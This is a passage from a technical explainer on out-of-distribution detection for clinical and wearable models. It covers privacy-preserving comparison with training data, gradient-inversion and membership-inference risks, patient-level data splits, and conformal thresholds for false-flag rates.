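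On Amsterdam UMC patients, the model trained on that hospital's own patients gave a higher risk to a patient who returned or died than to one who didn't in 76.5% of pairs, compared with 71.1% for the combined model. Dam and colleagues then grouped these patients by their OOD scores from the combined autoencoder. The combined model's performance stayed roughly level as patients became less familiar, though it should have fallen if the score tracked performance. The hospital's own model did get worse. Only among patients above the 99th percentile of scores did every model do worse.

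The score was therefore a poor guide to the combined model's errors for most patients, though an extreme value justified caution. Much of this pattern came from heart-surgery patients. When Dam and colleagues excluded them, all the models performed about equally well across the range of scores.

The autoencoders were more useful for comparing whole hospitals. Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery. On OLVG's patients, the scores from the Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.87 when the heart-surgery patients were left out. Before a new hospital adopts a model, a developer could use a comparison like this to find which patients the model needs more data on.

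However, differences in record-keeping can distort such comparisons. The hospitals took measurements at different frequencies. One reported a heart enzyme by mass and another by activity, so Dam and colleagues had to replace the enzyme's value with a note of whether it had been measured. Without such corrections, an autoencoder may detect differences in laboratory conventions rather than differences between patients.

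Some important differences between hospitals may not appear in the records. About half of OLVG's patients had undergone heart surgery, so its model was trained on many such patients. Yet it predicted an average risk of 8.5% for heart-surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, when the true rate was 2.2%. Dam and colleagues suggest that surgical techniques and local discharge rules may explain part of the difference.

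## Comparing a user's data with training data that cannot be shared

A detector has to compare a user's data with training data that are usually stored somewhere else. The developer has the training records, perhaps thousands of patients' ECGs, and typically can't copy them to users' phones. The user may not want to send a new reading to the developer. Both want to know whether the reading resembles the training records without revealing more than they must.

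The methods differ mainly in what crosses between the two parties, which determines what each can learn about the other.

| What crosses | What the developer can learn about the user | What the user can learn about the training group |
|---|---|---|
| A detector or summary statistics, sent to the device | Nothing, unless the device reports the result | The statistics, which can expose people in small groups |
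| Features of every training record, sent to the device | Nothing, unless the device reports the result | Much more, because each list of features comes from one record |
| Model updates, in both directions | The result, and possibly parts of the reading | Possibly something about the training records |
| Encrypted values, sent to a server | Nothing from the values themselves | Whatever the decrypted answers reveal |
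| Queries to a remote model | The whole reading | Whatever the answers reveal |

### Sending the detector to the device

Sending a finished detector to the user's phone protects the user best, because the reading never leaves the phone. Most of the detectors described so far can be sent this way, because they consist of a small network or a set of summary statistics. *ClaFR* uses only the prediction model's own weights. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who updates the model or adds a class can therefore recompute the detector without the training records.

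Summary statistics can still expose people in the training group, especially in small classes. Suppose a developer publishes an average heart rate of 71 for ten patients with a rare disease. Someone who knows that nine of the rates add up to 620 can work out that the tenth is 710 − 620 = 90. Gram scores can expose people more directly, because each stored bound is the exact value from one training recording.

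The stored features of a *k*-nearest-neighbour detector expose much more. Anyone with the model and a copy of a patient's recording can compute the recording's features and search the stored features for an exact match. A match shows that the recording was in the training set. If the set contains only people with heart failure, the match also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

### Protecting the training group with noise

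Differential privacy, the guarantee tuned by epsilon, has an exact definition. A randomised procedure *A* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set of results *S*,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. With epsilon at 1, replacing one person's data can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

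Developers can meet this condition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The average size of the noise, called its scale, is the largest change that one person could cause, divided by epsilon.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the average resting heart rate of 1,000 people. The software first clips every value to between 40 and 180 beats per minute, so replacing one person can change the total by at most 140 and the average by at most 0.14. With epsilon at 1, the added noise has a scale of 0.14 beats per minute and is smaller than 0.42 beats per minute 95% of the time. A detector on the phone can use the noisy average almost as well as the true one.

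Giving a single user's heart rate the same protection would make the reading useless. The average would cover only one person, so the noise would have a scale of 140, and a reading of 72 could easily reach the developer as 230 or −50.

With epsilon at 1, any result the developer sees can be at most 2.72 times as likely for one reading as for another, whatever kind of noise is used. If the developer sees flags for 5% of familiar readings, they can see flags for at most 13.6% of unfamiliar ones. Computing the score on the device needs no noise, so it protects a single user better.

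Even for the training group, noise does little harm only when the developer publishes a modest number of averages. Privacy loss adds up, so an epsilon of 1 has to cover all the statistics together. A Mahalanobis detector with 512 features and four classes needs about 133,000 numbers. Suppose the developer clips every feature to between 0 and 1, has 50,000 windows, each from a different person, and divides epsilon equally among the numbers. The noise on each covariance would then have a scale of about 2.7, although the covariance can't exceed 0.25. More efficient methods need less noise, but the simplest remedy is to publish fewer numbers. With ten features there are only 95, and the scale falls to about 0.002.

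The developer also has to add enough noise to protect each person, who may have supplied many windows. If 1,000 people each supplied 50 windows, replacing one person could change 50 windows at once, so the noise would have to be 50 times larger than it would be to protect a single window.

Minimum and maximum values are poorly suited to this treatment. In the worst case, one person can change the group's highest heart rate by the full 140 beats per minute, however large the group is. A developer who wants to protect the training group should therefore avoid detectors that rely on exact minimums or maximums.

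### Comparing a batch of readings

A phone can also collect a week of readings and ask whether the whole batch looks like the training data. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, mention two standard ones:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 60% of training readings are below 70 beats per minute but only 35% of the user's are, the gap at 70 is 25 percentage points.
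- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how similar readings are within each batch and subtracts how similar they are between batches. It can compare whole windows or lists of features.

Differential privacy makes the first test easy to run on a phone. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute one resting heart rate, and the developer publishes a noisy histogram with 14 bars, each ten beats per minute wide. Replacing one person can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1, a total change of 2. With epsilon at 1, the developer therefore adds noise to each bar with a scale of two people, or 0.2% of the group. The phone adds up the bars to get the cumulative curve and compares it with the user's readings.

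The harder problem is that one person's readings usually vary less than a population's. A healthy user's resting heart rate might stay between 58 and 64 all month, while the training group ranges from 45 to 95. With enough readings, a standard test would find a significant difference for almost everyone. Consecutive readings also resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the significance of a difference. The developer can instead compare each training participant's batch of readings with everyone else's, and flag a user only if the user's gap from the training group is larger than, say, 95% of those gaps. Another option is to compare users with their own past readings, which detects changes in the user rather than differences from the training data.

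### Training a network across two sites

Means and histograms leave out much of what the original records contain, so comparing a user's data with the records themselves might catch differences that summaries miss. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for medical images without moving either the training images or the new image.

*DIsoN* trains a network to tell the new image apart from the training images. If the image contains something they lack, such as a pacemaker, the network should separate it quickly. The developer's and the user's computers share the training and exchange only the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts:

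1. The developer copies the feature layers of the prediction model, adds a final layer with random parameters and sends this network to the user.
2. The developer trains one copy to answer 0 for training images. The user trains another copy to answer 1 for the new image.
3. The user sends the trained copy back. The developer averages the two copies, giving a weight of 0.8 to the developer's and 0.2 to the user's.
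4. Both sides test the averaged network. They stop when it has classified the new image correctly five times in a row and also classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.
5. Otherwise they start another round from the averaged network.

The fewer rounds this takes, the less familiar the image is. If a parameter is 2.0 in the developer's copy and 3.0 in the user's, the weighted average is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 2.2. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with one training step per round and suitable weights, averaging gives exactly the same network as training on all the images in one place. In their experiments, each side took many steps per round to reduce communication, so the match was approximate.

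In three of the tests, the OOD images contained artifacts that the training images lacked. The table compares AUROCs for *DIsoN*, Mahalanobis distance and *CIDER*, the best of the competing methods. *CIDER* trains the prediction network to group each class's features tightly.

| OOD images | *DIsoN* | *CIDER* | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with pacemakers | 83.9% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
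| Skin photographs with rulers | 88.0% | 83.4% | 72.7% |
| Breast ultrasound with text labels | 66.6% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Average | 79.5% | 74.0% | 63.0% |

The fourth dataset contained tissue images. On near-OOD images, which came from other cancers, scanners and staining methods, *DIsoN* had an average AUROC of 69.0%, compared with 64.5% for the next-best method. On far-OOD images it reached 98.3%, but a method that needs no communication with the developer reached 99.4%. The extra communication therefore helps mainly with subtle differences, where detection is still weak.

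A clinic that wanted to catch 95% of artifacts would apparently also have to flag more than half of its ordinary images. Wagner and colleagues report an average "FPR95" of 56.2% on the three artifact tests. This seems to be the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, the reverse of FPR95 as defined earlier, because their percentages match whole numbers of familiar test images, such as 38 of 56 for ultrasound and 57 of 142 for skin.

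These results are for a version that compares the new image only with training images from its predicted class. Without this restriction, the average AUROC is 78.3% and the FPR95 is 67.4%. The restriction reduces privacy because the user has to send the predicted class, so the developer learns, for example, that the model has diagnosed a malignant tumour.

The comparison also leaves out nearest neighbours on stored features, the most obvious way to use the training records directly, so the experiments don't show how *DIsoN* compares with a method that has those features on site.

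*DIsoN* would be hard to use on a wearable. It took between 40 seconds and four minutes to process each image, so a heart monitor that produced a new window every ten seconds would generate data 4 to 24 times faster than the method could process it. The network has roughly 11 million parameters, or about 45 MB at four bytes each, so sending it in both directions for 100 rounds would transfer about 9 GB. Wagner and colleagues hope to speed up the method by processing several images at once.

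The network can easily memorise a single image, so Wagner and colleagues randomly rotate, crop or otherwise alter the images during training. On skin photographs, this raised the AUROC by 13.7 percentage points. Adapting the method to wearable data would also mean replacing alterations such as flipping with ones that suit time series.

### What model updates reveal

*DIsoN* keeps the user's image on the user's computer, but every update the developer receives comes from training on that one image. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and Wagner and colleagues did not test whether a developer could reconstruct the image.

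In a very simple model, one division is enough to reconstruct the input from the gradients, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters. Suppose the model multiplies heart rate by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. The gradient for the weight is the prediction error times the heart rate, and the gradient for the constant is the error alone. If the error is −0.5 and the heart rate is 72, the gradients are −36 and −0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives 72.

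Deep networks usually require a search, called a gradient inversion attack. The attacker starts with a random input, computes the update it would produce and compares this with the real update. The attacker then adjusts the input to bring the two closer together, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the attack looks for the input *x* that minimises

*d*(*g*(*x*), *g**)

where *g** is the gradient the user sent, *g*(*x*) is the gradient for the guess, and *d* measures the difference between them.

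Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that such attacks get harder with larger batches, higher image resolution and several training steps between updates. A dishonest server can make the attacks more effective by altering the network before sending it, but the user's software can detect such changes. They advise developers to use large batches and several training steps between updates, and to have the user's software check every model it receives.

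Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report fairly reassuring results for images in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They attacked five modern networks trained on photographs, using updates computed from a single image, and only one network's updates yielded a partly recognisable picture. But the attack's success depended heavily on small design choices. It worked on one version of an 18-layer network and failed on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block. The resistant version became vulnerable when it normalised its signals with fixed averages instead of averages from the current image.

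The evidence on whether *DIsoN* would resist an attack is mixed. It normalises each image with that image's own averages, as the resistant network did, and takes many local steps, both of which may make an attack harder. But the user's batch always contains a single image, the developer knows its label is 1, and training can produce up to 300 updates from it. Settling the question would require testing an attack on *DIsoN* itself.

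Attackers can also use knowledge of what typical images look like, which Valadi and colleagues deliberately excluded. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses an image generator trained on similar pictures to reconstruct photographs, including faces at 128 × 128 pixels, from compact updates to a vision model. The developer of a skin-lesion app would have plenty of similar pictures for training such a generator. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) propose a defence for medical images and test it on several types of image.

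Wearable recordings may be easier to reconstruct than large images because they contain fewer numbers. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that reconstructs time series using their trends and repeating patterns. On most networks, its errors were between a half and a tenth as large as those of earlier attacks. Recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, were harder to attack because they discard some readings during processing. The test recordings included electricity use rather than health data, but heart rate and step counts also have strong daily patterns.

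Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables rather than images, so the reassuring image results don't show that the regulator was wrong. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to joint training, provided that the participants assess the risks.

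Updates also carry information from the developer to the user. In the *DIsoN* example, a user who knows the 0.8 weighting can recover the developer's parameter from the average: (2.2 − 0.2 × 3.0) / 0.8 = 2.0. That parameter reflects many training images, so it reveals less about each one. This protection is weaker for a rare class, which may contain very few images.

Adding noise to the updates would give a formal privacy guarantee, and *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) argues that robust protection requires either differential privacy or cryptography. But the limit on detection rates applies here too, because if the noise hides the user's one image well enough, the developer can't tell whether it is unusual. When thousands of users take part, a common protection is to encrypt the updates so that the developer sees only their total. This doesn't help with *DIsoN* because the total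 has only two contributions, and the developer can subtract the one it already knows to find the user's.

### Detectors trained across several hospitals

Training records are sometimes spread across hospitals that can't pool them. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records, and a central server averages the copies. Federated detectors such as *FOOGD* use this approach to learn how data differ between hospitals. According to Wagner and colleagues, these detectors then score new inputs without further training. The new patient's reading can therefore stay on site, and the user doesn't have to train with the developer for every image, as *DIsoN* requires.

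The privacy risk is mostly to the hospitals and their past patients. Brunner and Montuoro show that a participant can sometimes tell when another participant's data have changed. The attacker follows the rules but measures how the shared model's weights, internal features and gradients change from round to round. In some experiments, these measurements revealed a shift long before the model's accuracy did. Their example is a manufacturer that notices a competitor's new product. A hospital might similarly reveal an outbreak, or a change in which patients it admits.

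Hospitals can build a simpler federated detector by combining summary statistics. If one hospital has 600 patients with an average heart rate of 70 and another has 400 with an average of 80, the pooled average is (600 × 70 + 400 × 80) / 1,000 = 74. Adding totals of squares and products gives the covariance matrix, so the hospitals can compute a Mahalanobis score exactly without training a network together. They can also encrypt their totals so that the server sees only the sum, and add noise to protect individual patients.

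### Computing on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The phone encrypts its features and sends them to the server, which computes an encrypted answer that only the phone can decrypt. A Mahalanobis score for one class suits this method well because it consists entirely of additions and multiplications. Checking whether the score exceeds a threshold is harder, so the phone might do that after decrypting the score.

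Encryption is slow, however. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation*, reduce the cost by encrypting only part of the data. Their system, *SecDOOD*, works in four steps:

1. The device turns a video into features, arranged in channels.
2. It encrypts the more informative half of the channels and sets the rest to zero.
3. A server uses the encrypted features to compute the parameters of a small classifier suited to that device, without decrypting them.
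4. The device decrypts the parameters and uses the classifier to score the video.

The device does 16% more computation than it would running an ordinary model, mostly for encryption and decryption. Detection was little worse with half the channels dropped, and sometimes better. In one set of far-OOD tests, *SecDOOD* had an average AUROC of 82.2%, against 80.3% for the best methods that train on the device. In another, it scored 93.9%, against 95.1% for nearest neighbours.

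The 16% does not include the server's calculations on encrypted data or the delay in sending that data, and the system needs a stable connection. The encryption protects only new videos, not the familiar ones used to train the server's model. Encryption could add less overhead for a watch that sends a few numbers, but Li and colleagues tested only video.

Secret sharing avoids encrypting the numbers but needs two servers. The phone could split a heart rate of 72 into 5,031 and −4,959 and send one number to each server. Neither number looks like a heart rate, but they add up to 72. Each server can add such numbers on its own, but the two must exchange messages to multiply them, which slows the calculation. The protection disappears if the two operators compare their numbers.

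Both techniques hide the inputs but reveal the resulting score, and a user can work out the server's private statistics from enough scores. Suppose a server computes a squared Mahalanobis distance for heart rate alone, using a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A user submits 60 and 80 and gets a score of 1 both times. The mean must therefore be halfway between them, at 70, and the standard deviation must be 10. With 512 features, the same method would take more than 100,000 queries.

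### Asking a remote model

If the model runs on the developer's server, the user may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to detect unseen classes in this situation. Its method, *MixDiff*, tests how easily a prediction changes when the user blends the input with something else.

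Suppose a model is 95% confident that a new picture shows a bus, though it actually shows a train. The user also has a genuine picture of a bus, which gets the same confidence. Blending each with a picture of a camel lowers the confidence to 40% for the train and 75% for the bus. If the OOD score is 1 minus the confidence, the blended pictures score 0.60 and 0.25, and the difference of 0.35 counts as evidence that the train is unfamiliar. *MixDiff* averages this difference over several blends:

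*MixDiff* = (1/*RN*) Σᵣ Σᵢ (*s*ᵢᵣ − *s**ᵢᵣ)

Here *N* is the number of pictures used for blending and *R* is the number of blending proportions. *s*ᵢᵣ and *s**ᵢᵣ are the scores of the blended new and familiar pictures. The user multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the new picture's original score.

Each new input needs *N* × *R* extra queries, but as few as two gave some benefit. The user can score the blended familiar pictures in advance. Across five image tests, *MixDiff* raised the average AUROC of the confidence score from 87.5% to 88.9%. When the model returned a label without probabilities, the average was 63.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A developer who hides the probabilities to protect the training group therefore makes it much harder for users to check the model.

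*MixDiff* protects the training records from direct copying but does little to protect the user, who has to send the reading to the developer. The user also needs some familiar examples, which for a health model would probably have to come from a public dataset. Lee, Byun and colleagues tested the method only on images and text. Blending two ECGs whose beats don't line up could produce extra spikes that make even a familiar recording look unfamiliar, so a health version would need its own way of blending.

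### What a score or verdict gives away

Even if nobody sees the user's reading, the detector's result can reveal something about it. In the chest X-ray test for *DIsoN*, the training images contained no pacemakers and the OOD images did, so a flag is evidence that the patient has one. Similarly, if a health app trains its model without people who have a certain rare condition, a flag is evidence that the user has that condition.

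A single flag usually provides little information. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users has a condition missing from the training data, and the detector flags 80% of their readings and 5% of everyone else's. With one reading from each of 100,000 users, it would flag 80 people with the condition and 4,995 without it, so a flagged user would have a 1.6% chance of having the condition. If flags on different days were independent, three in a row would raise the chance to about 80%. Real flags aren't independent, because the same healthy people may be flagged repeatedly, but a history of flags is still more informative than a single flag.

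Encrypting the reading doesn't prevent this if the developer sees the result. In *DIsoN*, the developer necessarily sees it, because the score is the number of rounds. Someone watching the connection might also infer it from how long the exchange lasts. A phone that computes the score itself can keep the result private, and the app can ask the user before sending flags to the developer for monitoring.

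Scores can also reveal who was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) defines a membership inference attack as an attempt to predict whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so an attacker can submit someone's record and look for an unusually small error. In one early version, described in *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), the attacker first trains imitation models on similar data to learn how confidence differs between training examples and other examples. An attacker can also use an OOD detector's score, since an unusually low one may mean that the record was in the training set.

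The attacker may not need the whole record. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who knows a few facts about a woman and wants to find out whether a hospital used her record to train a diagnostic model. The attack fills in the missing values to minimize the model's error, then uses an anomaly detector to judge whether the completed record looks realistic. On an image dataset with 40% of the values missing, the AUROC was about 60%, only slightly better than guessing. The attacker also needed full access to the model, which users have if it runs on their phones and the developer hasn't locked it down.

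Models that better recognize unfamiliar inputs may be more vulnerable to membership inference attacks. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) point out that overconfident models are also confident about many inputs outside their training data, which leads attackers to mistake those inputs for training data. When they trained a dog-breed classifier with softened labels to make it less overconfident, the AUROC of a confidence-based attack rose from 78% to 86%. Another correction reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy just as much but left the AUROC at 78%, so the trade-off depends on the method. Their experiments tested classifiers, not OOD detectors.

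Membership attacks also make many mistakes. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that they are too inaccurate to identify individual records, but may be better at showing that someone from a certain subgroup was in the data. This would reduce the privacy risk to Alice, though by less if the subgroup is her small village.

Developers can protect the training data by having the detector return a verdict instead of an exact score and by limiting the number of queries. However, query limits work only on a server. A detector on the phone keeps the user's reading private, but anyone can query it as often as they like. Differential privacy removes the need for query limits, because its guarantee on the published statistics holds however many queries an attacker makes. With epsilon set to 1, an attacker who wrongly identifies 5% of people outside the training data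 as members can correctly identify at most 13.6% of the people in it.

For most wearables, it is therefore sensible to start with a small set of noisy statistics on the device and add more complicated methods if tests show that it misses important cases. But the differential privacy guarantee covers only those statistics. If the phone also holds a prediction model trained on the same people without differential privacy, an attacker can query that model instead to learn about them.

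## Choosing a threshold and testing the detector before release

A developer can choose a detector's false-flag rate in advance, because it depends only on familiar inputs, and the team already has some of those. The detection rate depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet, so a developer can only estimate it for the kinds of unfamiliar input they have thought of. A sensible order of work is:

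1. Divide the people into training, calibration and test groups, with all of each person's recordings in one group.
2. Write down the shifts that the product is likely to meet in use.
3. Build a near-OOD and a far-OOD test for each shift.
4. Fix the threshold using familiar recordings from the calibration group.
5. Run the tests once and report the results separately for each group of users, device and type of shift.

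### Separating people as well as windows

Many developers cut recordings into overlapping windows and randomly assign them to training or testing. Two windows of *L* readings that start *s* readings apart share (*L* − *s*)/*L* of their data. In an example from *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), windows of 700 readings start one reading apart and share 99.86% of their data, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows in the training set. With random splits, starting the windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered the models' precision by a median of 25.6 percentage points. Having fewer training windows may explain part of that drop.

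Removing the overlap isn't enough, because a model can also learn to recognise a person's gait or heartbeat. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reviewed 63 studies that used brain recordings to identify disorders. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

An OOD detector's threshold is too low when its calibration windows come from the same people as its training windows. With a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, each calibration window has close neighbours from its own wearer, so its OOD score is low. A threshold that flags 5% of these windows might flag 15% of the windows from a new customer, who has no windows in the training data.

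*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends splitting by family, device or recording, rather than by person, where these link the data. It also warns against normalising the whole dataset before splitting it. Participant IDs also need checking. *IMU-Bench* (2026) found an activity dataset in which one training participant appeared again in the test set under a different ID. Models correctly classified 88–100% of this person's clips, compared with 38–88% for the other five test participants.

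*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that even after a correct split, test windows from the same person are not independent. Suppose 20 people supply 1,000 windows each, and differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in flagging. The false-flag rate measured on these 20,000 windows is about as precise as one measured on 20,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 198 independent windows. Recruiting more people would improve the estimate far more than recording the same people for longer.

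### Building tests for the expected shifts

The list of shifts should come from how people will use the product. For a watch that checks the heart rhythm of people at rest, it might begin like this:

| Expected shift | Near-OOD test | Far-OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The next model of the same watch | An optical pulse signal sent in place of an ECG |
| Fit | A strap one notch too loose | A watch lying on a table |
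| Activity | Fidgeting in a chair | Cycling |
| Population | Adults older than any in training | Infants |
| Disease | Occasional early beats, if training left them out | A rhythm with no distinct beats |

Researchers disagree about where to get the data for unseen classes. Gungor and colleagues held out classes within one dataset, which stops a detector from succeeding by recognising the sensor. Lunardi and colleagues, who test on other datasets, object that held-out classes leave out the changes in device and setting that occur in practice. They also argue that, when a dataset has few classes, holding some out makes it hard to distinguish OOD detection from the narrower task of spotting new classes.

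Each side is right about what the other's test leaves out. The two tests belong in different cells of the same table:

| | Class present in training | Class absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| **Same device and setting** | Familiar data, which give the false-flag rate | Held-out classes, as in *TS-OOD* |
| **New device or setting** | Neither test | Other datasets, as in *HyperTF* |

Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar windows, 6% of windows showing a new disease on the same watch, and 90% of windows from a new watch, whether or not the disease is new. It would score very well when tested on another dataset recorded with a different watch, because it detects the change of watch, even though it barely detects new diseases. Testing on held-out classes would reveal this fault, but would not reveal the opposite one, where a detector flags new diseases but misses a failing sensor.

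The empty cell needs its own test. A team could ask people to wear the old watch on one wrist and the new one on the other, then swap them halfway through. Both watches then record the same person, activity and heart rhythm, so a difference in flagging must come from the device. The team can also check whether predictions are worse on the new watch, which helps it decide what to do with a flag.

Existing collections also need some care. One archive that Lunardi and colleagues used includes pairs such as FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, which appear to differ only in the amount of training data. No detector could or should separate such a pair, so counting one dataset as OOD for the other makes near-OOD results look slightly worse than they are.

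### Fixing the false-flag rate with conformal p-values

The simplest way to set a threshold is to sort the calibration group's OOD scores and pick the value that 5% of them exceed. Conformal p-values refine this and come with a guarantee on the false-flag rate. *CODiT* computes them from its network's errors, but *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the same calculation works with any OOD score. If *m* of the *n* calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, *p* = (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1). The detector flags the input if *p* is at or below α, the highest false-flag rate the developer will accept.

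With 99 calibration scores and α at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

The guarantee holds because a familiar input's score comes from the same source as the other 99, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5%. This is true however bad the detector is. A detector that assigned scores at random would also have a false-flag rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

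With *n* calibration scores, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-flag rate of 1% needs at least 99 scores. With 50, the detector would never flag anything at that setting.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration groups a team might have recruited. Bates, Candès and colleagues stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a developer has just one group, which may give a higher false-flag rate than the average. With 99 independent scores and α at 5%, about one team in 20 would have an actual rate above 9%. With 999 scores, about one in 20 would have a rate above roughly 6.2%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that keep the rate within its limit for all but a chosen share of teams, but a detector that uses them misses more OOD inputs.

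Sharing one calibration group also links the p-values of different inputs. If the group happens to have low scores, every new input looks a little stranger than it should. Bates and colleagues show that this raises the false-alarm rate when Fisher's method combines the p-values of a whole batch of inputs. If the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a nominal 5% rate becomes 20.5%.

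### Why one person's readings break the guarantee

The symmetry argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely in any order. One person's successive readings aren't exchangeable, because a reading resembles its neighbours more than readings from last month, and the whole series can shift when the person gets fitter or starts a new medicine. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares this kind of shift to a website suddenly becoming popular. A forecast calibrated on the site's quiet days then keeps missing by more than the calibration errors allow for.

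False alarms become much more common when windows overlap. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a monitor that accumulates evidence from successive p-values and raises an alarm when there is enough. The simulated data never changed, so every alarm was false, and the theory allowed an average of at most 3 in 60 runs. The monitor raised 2 or 3 when each score used fresh data, but 58 or 59 when consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 data points. Spacing the scores to remove the overlap restored the guarantee in this simulation. On real series such as electricity use and weather, spacing greatly reduced the alarms, but the guarantee still did not apply.

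A developer can keep a weaker guarantee by calibrating on one randomly chosen window per person. If new users come from the same population, the false-flag rate is then at most α for a random window from a random new user. But a 5% rate across users could mean that 90% of them never get a false flag and the other 10% get one on half their windows.

The right calibration data therefore depend on whether the detector is for new people or for people already in the data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats these cases separately. For a person already in the data, one valid approach uses only that person's observations, but it assumes they are independent, and consecutive watch readings are not. For new people, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves that a method designed for repeated measurements can restore the average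 guarantee without discarding the repeats.

Another approach gives some calibration scores more weight than others. Many time-series methods give older scores less weight, while *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns the weights from the data. Favouring recent scores suits a user whose fitness is changing, but it could also make the detector treat readings from a slowly loosening strap as normal.

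### How many flags are right

A false-flag rate of 5% sounds low until a watch applies it all day. Ten-second windows make 8,640 a day. Suppose 1% of them are OOD, and the detector has a detection rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 5%:

- Of about 86 OOD windows, it flags 52.
- Of about 8,554 familiar windows, it flags 428.

Only 52 of the 480 flags, or 11%, are right, and the user gets a false one every three or four minutes. In general, if *b* is the share of inputs that are OOD, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

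*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *b*. Gungor and colleagues test on equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, and with that mix 92% of the same detector's flags would be right. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the mix, so a developer can't see this problem from either figure. For half the watch's flags to be right, its false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.6% while it still detected the same share of OOD inputs.

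Statisticians often control the share of false flags directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/*m*, and flags everything up to that point, where α is the expected share of flags that are false. To flag 86 of the day's 8,640 windows with α at 10%, the 86th p-value has to be below about 0.001, which requires more than 1,000 calibration scores. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the share of false flags when the p-values share a calibration set. Their proof assumes that the new inputs are independent, but windows recorded from one wrist over a day are not.

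A simpler remedy is to wait for several flagged windows before warning the user. Suppose the watch reports a minute only if at least three of its six windows are flagged. If the windows were independent, a familiar minute would have a 0.22% chance of being reported, and a minute that was OOD throughout would have an 82% chance. With 1% of minutes OOD, the user would get about 12 correct reports and 3 false ones a day, so 79% of the reports would be correct.

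Neighbouring windows aren't independent, though, because the same cause often affects all of them. Suppose the detector flags 41% of familiar windows during the tenth of the day when the wearer is lying on that arm, and 1% at other times, which still averages 5%. The rule would now produce about 68 false reports a day instead of 3, and only 15% of reports would be right. If all six windows in a minute always gave the same result, the share of correct reports would fall back to 11%.

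Waiting longer between the windows that count toward a warning makes them less alike, and asking the user to refit the watch before the next one may remove the shared cause. The team should calibrate the whole warning rule, not just the score for one window. For example, it could take one full day from each of 99 calibration people, count the reported minutes in each day, and warn a user only when their count for the day exceeds the fifth-highest of the 99. The conformal guarantee then covers a random day from a new user and accounts for the dependence within that day. It is still an average over people, and it allows false warnings on 5% of days, which is 50,000 a day with a million users.

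### Pairing conformal prediction with an OOD check

Conformal methods can also control how often a prediction is wrong. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, as long as the data are exchangeable. *TRUECAM*, a system that classifies lung cancer from images of tissue slides, combines this with an OOD check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, used it to distinguish two subtypes. For a coverage of 95%, the conformal part works as follows:

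1. For each of 100 calibration patients, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct subtype from 1.
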